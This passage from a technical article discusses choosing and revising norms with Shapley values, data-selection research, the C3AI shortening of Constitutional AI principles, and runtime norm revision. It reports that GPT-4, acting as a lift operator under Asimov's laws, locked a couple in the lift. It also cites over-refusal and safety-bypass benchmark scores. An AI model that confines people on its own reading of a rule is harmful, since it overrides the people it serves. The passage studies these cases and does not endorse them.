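Exact shares add little when choosing which norms to keep, because computing them requires simulating every coalition, and the designer can find the best set of each size in those results. Montes and Sierra, for example, could have looked up the best pair of tax norms in their sixteen alignments. Shares can help with the choice only when the designer has estimated them from a sample of coalitions.

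### Selecting training data by share

Machine-learning researchers have tested this kind of selection on training data. The players are training examples, and a coalition's score is usually the accuracy of a model trained only on the coalition's examples. The standard method, Data Shapley, keeps the examples with the highest shares.

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example much like the one with norms A, B and C, in which three clients supply data. In one version, each client has data from a different source, so any two clients together reach a score of 2/3. In the other, clients 1 and 2 hold the same data from two sources, and client 3 has data from the third. Clients 1 and 2 still reach 2/3 together, but clients 1 and 3 reach the full score of 1. Each client's share is 1/3 in both versions, so a buyer cannot tell from the shares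 whether to replace client 2 with client 3.

Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any list of shares and any two sets, the first set does better in some game with those shares, and the second does better in another. If nothing else is known about the game, choosing between sets by their shares is therefore no more reliable than guessing.

Shares can still be useful for norms. With only two norms, such as the toll and the driving ban, the difference between their shares equals the difference between their alignments when each is applied alone. The theorem also allows scores of any size, whereas alignment has fixed limits. These limits and the known dependencies between norms made the shares informative in the tax system designed for equality.

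Wang and colleagues extend the result to leave-one-out losses. The extension can't hold for sets missing exactly one item, since the losses rank those sets directly, but it is a reason against planning a series of cuts from one round of losses.

They also identify conditions under which selecting items by their shares works well. One is that the items divide into good and bad, and replacing a bad item with a good one never lowers the score, whatever else is in the set. Keeping the items with the highest shares then gives the best possible set if the number kept equals the number of good items. Norms A and C do not meet this condition, because replacing A with C raises alignment from 0.6 to 0.85 when B is present but lowers it from 0.6 to 0.25 when B is absent.

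Keeping the items with the highest shares also gives the best set of every size if each item has a fixed weight and the score depends only on the total weight and never falls as that total rises. Several fines for the same offence might work this way, if drivers stop offending once the fines add up to a certain amount. The largest fines would then have the highest shares and would be the right ones to keep.

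To test the first condition, Wang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on selected data and compared the results with those from 50,000 random selections of each size. On clean data, selection by share did slightly better or worse than the random average and much worse than the best random selection. When they mislabeled many of the examples, selection by share came close to or surpassed the best random selection.

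For norms, this suggests that shares are more useful for finding harmful rules in a mixed list than for shortening a list of useful rules that overlap. A designer can get some warning that shares may select poorly by fitting a formula with fixed weights to the alignments already simulated to calculate them. In the data experiments, selections were good when the formula fit well and varied widely in quality when it fit poorly.

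*Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failures to the order of selection. The value of the second item depends on which item came first, but a ranking by share fixes the whole order in advance. For the three norms, the share order A, B, C gives alignments of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.85 as each norm is added, an average of 0.68. The best order, A, C, B, gives 0.6, 0.85 and 0.85, an average of 0.77.

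For scores with diminishing returns, Chi and colleagues show that selection by share gets worse as a quantity called curvature increases:

curvature = 1 − the smallest value, over all items, of (contribution when added last / contribution when added first)

Curvature is 0 if the items do not interact. Norm A contributes 0.6 when added first and 0 when added last, so the three norms have a curvature of 1, the maximum. Finding the best order requires scoring every coalition, which is impossible for large datasets, so Chi and colleagues fit a simpler model of the score and then add the most useful item at each step. This did substantially better than existing methods based on shares.

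Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, keep the Shapley value but calculate it separately for each test case. A single overall share doesn't show which test cases an item helps with, so selecting by share can pick duplicates or examples that all belong to one class. Their method, NASH, adds up the selected items' shares for each case and gives less and less credit for cases that the selection already covers.

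Suppose that 60 out of 100 test cases go well if A or B is in force and 25 go well if C is. A and B each have a share of 0.5 in the 60 cases, and C has a share of 1 in the 25. Simply adding the shares gives 60 for A and B and 55 for A and C, so the duplicates win. NASH instead converts the sum x for each case into 1 − e^(−λx), where λ determines how quickly the credit levels off. With λ = 4:

A and B: 60 × (1 − e⁻⁴) + 25 × 0 ≈ 58.9

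A and C: 60 × (1 − e⁻²) + 25 × (1 − e⁻⁴) ≈ 76.4

NASH therefore keeps A and C. It needs no extra model training because calculating the overall accuracy already produces the results for individual cases. In Tian and colleagues' main experiments, which included fine-tuning language models, NASH outperformed random selection and ordinary Data Shapley at every selection size.

They also tried other ways of weighting coalitions. Giving more weight to small coalitions could help when very few items were to be kept. Giving more weight to large coalitions, of which leave-one-out is the extreme case, worked poorly even when many items were to be kept, because it led to bad choices early on. This supports using shares rather than a single round of losses, but it is not evidence against measuring the losses again after every cut.

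NASH could be useful for AI principles, which designers can test on many separate prompts. It would not work for the equality score in the tax simulation, because the Gini index depends on the whole distribution of wealth and cannot be calculated case by case.

Redundancy causes the same problem when researchers select the inputs of a model. *MinShap* (2026) describes a chain in which one variable influences a second, the second influences a third, and only the third directly influences the outcome. The first adds no information once the third is known, but it can still have a positive share because it is informative when the third is missing. *MinShap* proposes replacing the average with a measure aimed at redundancy. For norms, a simple option would be the smallest contribution to any coalition, which is 0 for A and B and 0.25 for C. But these scores also wouldn't show the designer that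 one of the duplicates, A or B, has to stay.

### From 58 AI principles to 15

In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares possible answers according to written principles, and its choices help to train an AI system. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) shortened one of Anthropic's lists from 58 principles to 15. They used exploratory graph analysis, not Shapley values. Psychologists use this statistical method to group related items and shorten questionnaires.

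The selection had four steps:

1. Llama-3-8B, a small language model, read 300 conversations that each had two possible answers. It chose between the answers once for each principle.
2. For every principle, the researchers recorded which choices matched those that people had made, and calculated how closely the records of different principles were correlated.
3. They treated the principles as points in a network, linked them according to these correlations, and used the analysis to find groups.
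4. They kept principles that were not redundant, that landed in the same group when they repeated the analysis on resampled data, and that had strong enough links to the rest of the network. The thresholds were 0.25 for redundancy, 0.9 for stability and 0.25 for the strength of the links.

This took 58 × 300 = 17,400 choices and no training. Measuring leave-one-out losses would have required training 59 models, and computing exact shares would have required training 2⁵⁸ models, or about 288 quadrillion.

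Kyrychenko and colleagues then trained two versions of a model on the same 11,230 conversations, one with the full list of principles and one with the short list. The baseline in the table is the model before this training.

| Test | Baseline | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting attempts to bypass safety rules | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Excessive caution (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
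| Handling of misuse | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| General knowledge | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| Mathematics | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

The short list did clearly better on the first test, and the other differences were 0.03 or less. At least on these benchmarks, the 43 discarded principles seem to have added little as a group.

A second comparison supports this. Another copy of Llama-3-8B judged whether the trained models' answers followed each of the 58 principles better than the baseline's answers did. The model trained on 15 principles won 45.9% of the time, and the model trained on all 58 won 45.5%. The 15-principle model did at least as well as the 58-principle model on several principles it was not trained on. For example, it won 63.3% of comparisons on the principle of not appearing to give medical advice, while the 58-principle model won 62.0%.

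But both averages are below 50%, so by this judge's standard, training on the principles made the answers follow them slightly less well overall. Some of the worst results were for principles on the short list. For example, the model trained on that list won only 24.3% of comparisons on putting humanity's good before the assistant's own interests. Two lists can produce similar results partly because the model learns little from many of the principles on either list.

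The comparison also does not show that these 15 principles were a particularly good choice, because Kyrychenko and colleagues did not train a model on 15 principles picked at random. If training used one random principle per conversation, each principle came up about 750 times with the short list and about 190 times with the full list. The extra repetition could explain some of the improvement.

The correlations may also be unreliable. In a separate check, Llama-3-8B picked the intended answer 90% of the time when given the relevant principle, but also 77% of the time when given a principle written for a different question. Kyrychenko and colleagues say this is mostly because many principles apply to more than one question. It could also mean that the model often picks the same answer whatever the principle, which would make unrelated principles look redundant.

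The list still contains obvious overlap. Four of the 15 principles are slightly different wordings of the same instruction, to choose the answer least likely to offend people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. The analysis may favour such principles, because near-copies are strongly linked to one another and reliably end up in the same group. As with norms A and B, a designer could probably remove any one of them without much effect, but removing all four might matter a great deal.

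Grouping can suggest which principles to test for removal, but it measures how similar the choices they lead to are, not what each principle contributes to the trained model. Two principles may lead to the same choices in 300 ordinary conversations but differ in the rare case that one of them was written for.

### Which way to change a norm

Adjusting a norm is often more useful than deleting it. A norm's share compares its present setting only with its baseline, so it doesn't show whether a higher or lower setting would be better. Suppose a town's only norm is a speed limit, and alignment with the town's values is 0.2 without a limit, 0.5 at 90 km/h, 0.7 at 50 km/h and 0.5 at 30 km/h. The limit has a share of 0.3 at both 90 and 30 km/h, but the town should lower it if it is 90 and raise it if it is 30.

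Nor does the size of a share indicate how much an adjustment could achieve. In the simplified tax calculation with equal payouts and no evaders, a flat tax of 27% had a share of 0.64. At 10%, the share would be 0.45:

| Tax rate | Share of tax norm | Gain from raising the rate by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.0244 |
| 27% | 0.64 | 0.0033 |

A small increase in the tax with the smaller share would produce about seven times as much gain as a small increase in the other. A designer considering such a change should simulate the change itself, as some economists do with small increases in real taxes.

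After some norms are cut, the remaining ones may also need new settings. Suppose that cameras and patrols each catch 10% of speeding drivers and the fine is €100. If no driver is caught by both, a speeding driver pays €20 on average. Without patrols this falls to €10, but doubling the fine restores it. If drivers respond only to the average penalty, removing the patrols causes a leave-one-out loss when the fine stays at €100, but not when it is doubled.

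The leave-one-out loss at fixed settings is an upper limit on the loss after the other norms are adjusted, because the designer can always keep the old settings if no others are better. A small loss is therefore good evidence that the designer can remove the norm, but even when the loss is large, adjusting the other norms might compensate for removing it.

Finding out requires another search. Montes and Sierra searched with a genetic algorithm that tested 100 candidates at a time for up to 500 rounds, simulating each candidate 500 times. One search could therefore take as many as 25 million runs, compared with 8,000 for all the shares. Even rough information about which changes are worth a new search could save a lot of computing time.

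This is close to what Montes and Sierra propose. They want the shares and the measure of compatibility between values to help the designer reconsider the choices made before the search. The designer may then change the norms' parameters or the formula for alignment, search again and analyse the new result, repeating this until both the alignment and the analysis are acceptable. Montes and Sierra do not present shares as a rule for deleting norms.

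In the tax system designed for fairness, for example, the redistribution norm had a share of 0.45, which shows that fairness depends heavily on its payout. That payout also impoverishes honest agents. A designer who finds this unacceptable could set a minimum payout for the poorest group, or add the wealth of honest agents to the fairness formula, and then search again. Montes and Sierra do not report such a second search, so their paper does not show whether using the shares leads to better norms.

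Written principles can also need rewording. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that models can interpret the same rule in different ways. They had GPT-4 act as a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let people come to harm. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic, GPT-4's answer was to lock them in the lift.

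To find ambiguous rules, He and colleagues ask a panel of models whether an answer complies with a rule and measure how much the models disagree. They then revise the rule to reduce the disagreement, much as a government agency clarifies a vague law. Revising the rules and instructing the models on how to interpret them each made the panel's judgements significantly more consistent on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations.

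Such a test could stop a designer from deleting a principle that only needs clearer wording. A vague principle's share may be close to 0 if the model keeps changing its interpretation, so that the principle improves some answers and worsens others. But a panel can agree on a bad reading of a rule, so agreement does not guarantee alignment.

### Learning from a running system

Calculating a norm's share requires a simulation in which the designer can switch norms off. *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2020) instead describes a way to revise norms by observing a system in operation. Its example is a simulated ring road with two lanes. One norm limits speed to 50 km/h, with a fine of €100, and another requires 2 metres between cars, with a fine of €20. The city wants cars to complete the loop quickly and as few as possible to stop.

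The system records whether drivers obey each norm, whether the city meets its objectives, how dense the traffic is, and whether there is an obstacle on the road. A Bayesian network, which models how the probabilities of different events depend on one another, learns from these data how obeying or violating the norms relates to meeting the objectives under different conditions.

The system combines this with an estimate of the drivers' preferences, including how much each type of driver would pay to go fast or drive close to the car ahead. If a driver will pay up to €100 to speed, a €20 fine won't prevent it. Better traffic flow when drivers obey the speed limit is a reason to raise the fine above what such drivers will pay, while better flow when they break the limit is a reason to lower it. Dell’Anna and colleagues deliberately don't assume that violations are always bad, so the data can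 support either a higher or a lower fine, which a share cannot do.

*Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) tested two such strategies for changing the fine attached to a single norm. In a traffic simulator, they found good settings faster than strategies that did not use the learned information. The 2020 paper extends the approach to six strategies and several norms at once, and reports that the method quickly identified the best revisions.

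Both studies assume accurate estimates of the drivers' preferences. The learned relationship may also partly reflect other influences on traffic. For example, drivers might obey the distance norm mainly when the road is clear, when traffic would flow well largely regardless of the norm. Including traffic density and obstacles in the model helps, but a real road would have other, unrecorded influences. A simulation avoids this problem because the designer changes the norm and keeps everything else the same.

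A later method changes what a norm prohibits, not just its fine. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues study prohibitions with three parts: a condition that activates the rule, the behaviour it forbids, and the point at which it ends. For example, cars entering the second kilometre of a motorway may not exceed 70 km/h until they reach the seventh.

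The method starts from records of individual journeys, each marked as good or bad for the system's objectives, and searches for a revised rule that prohibits the bad journeys and permits the good ones. It can weaken a rule to prohibit fewer journeys, strengthen it to prohibit more, or alter it to prohibit different ones. For instance, if many bad journeys involved speeding in the eighth kilometre, extending the 70 km/h limit to the ninth would strengthen the rule and prohibit those journeys.

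Dell'Anna and colleagues ran 100 motorway simulations, each with a randomly generated norm and 1,500 vehicles. Three quarters of the vehicles always obeyed the norm and the rest ignored it. A journey was good if it took less than 450 seconds and the vehicle's emissions stayed below a limit. A norm's accuracy is the fraction of journeys it classifies correctly, by prohibiting bad ones and allowing good ones.

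| Norm | Average accuracy | Average gain | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.54 | – | – |
| Weakened | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Strengthened | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Altered | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The medians show that large improvements to some norms account for much of the average gain. At least half of the norms did not improve when strengthened. Across further experiments, which included revising several norms together, accuracy rose by about 30% on the journeys used for the revision but only by about 13% on new ones, so some of the revisions fitted peculiarities of the original data.

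Accuracy also measures how well a norm sorts journeys that have already taken place, not what happens after the authorities introduce the new norm. Drivers who obey a stricter limit may cause congestion behind them, and those who ignored the old rule may ignore the new one too. Dell'Anna and colleagues leave it to future work to build the method into a system that keeps monitoring behaviour and revising norms. The simulations therefore show that behavioural data can suggest a direction for revision, but not that the revised norms reduced emissions or travel times.

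### Norms that conflict with people's values

These methods revise norms to meet objectives such as faster traffic. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (2026), by Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues including Dell'Anna, observes that most research on revising norms aims at effectiveness or compliance rather than agreement with values. The paper deals with the values of people who act through software agents, whereas Montes and Sierra score a society by a value the designer has chosen.

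Ajmeri and colleagues describe several kinds of mismatch. A vaccination requirement may conflict with someone's religious beliefs, or remain in force after a pandemic ends. Most passengers may ignore a strict mask rule. Someone with a lung disease may have to work among people without masks, even though nobody is breaking a rule.

Compliance rates do not reveal all of these mismatches, because people who obey a norm may agree with it or may fear the penalty. Ajmeri and colleagues therefore call for measures that distinguish these motives, show how far norms promote or harm people's values, and track changes over time. They suggest looking for patterns of violations, complaints and loss of trust, since a single violation may mean nothing.

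They propose first using these measures to identify the norms that contribute to a mismatch, then searching for possible changes to conditions, penalties or priorities, and finally letting the people affected help choose among them. Shares or leave-one-out losses could help with the first step if the designer had a model of the system and a score based on people's actual values. The last step matters because people's values differ, and a revision that raises the average score may make things worse for a minority.

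Ajmeri and colleagues do not assume that norms should always change to fit people's values. People may also reconsider their values after experiencing the effects of a rule, and they may fail to coordinate if norms change too quickly. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments, so it leaves open how large or lasting a mismatch should be before anyone revises a norm.
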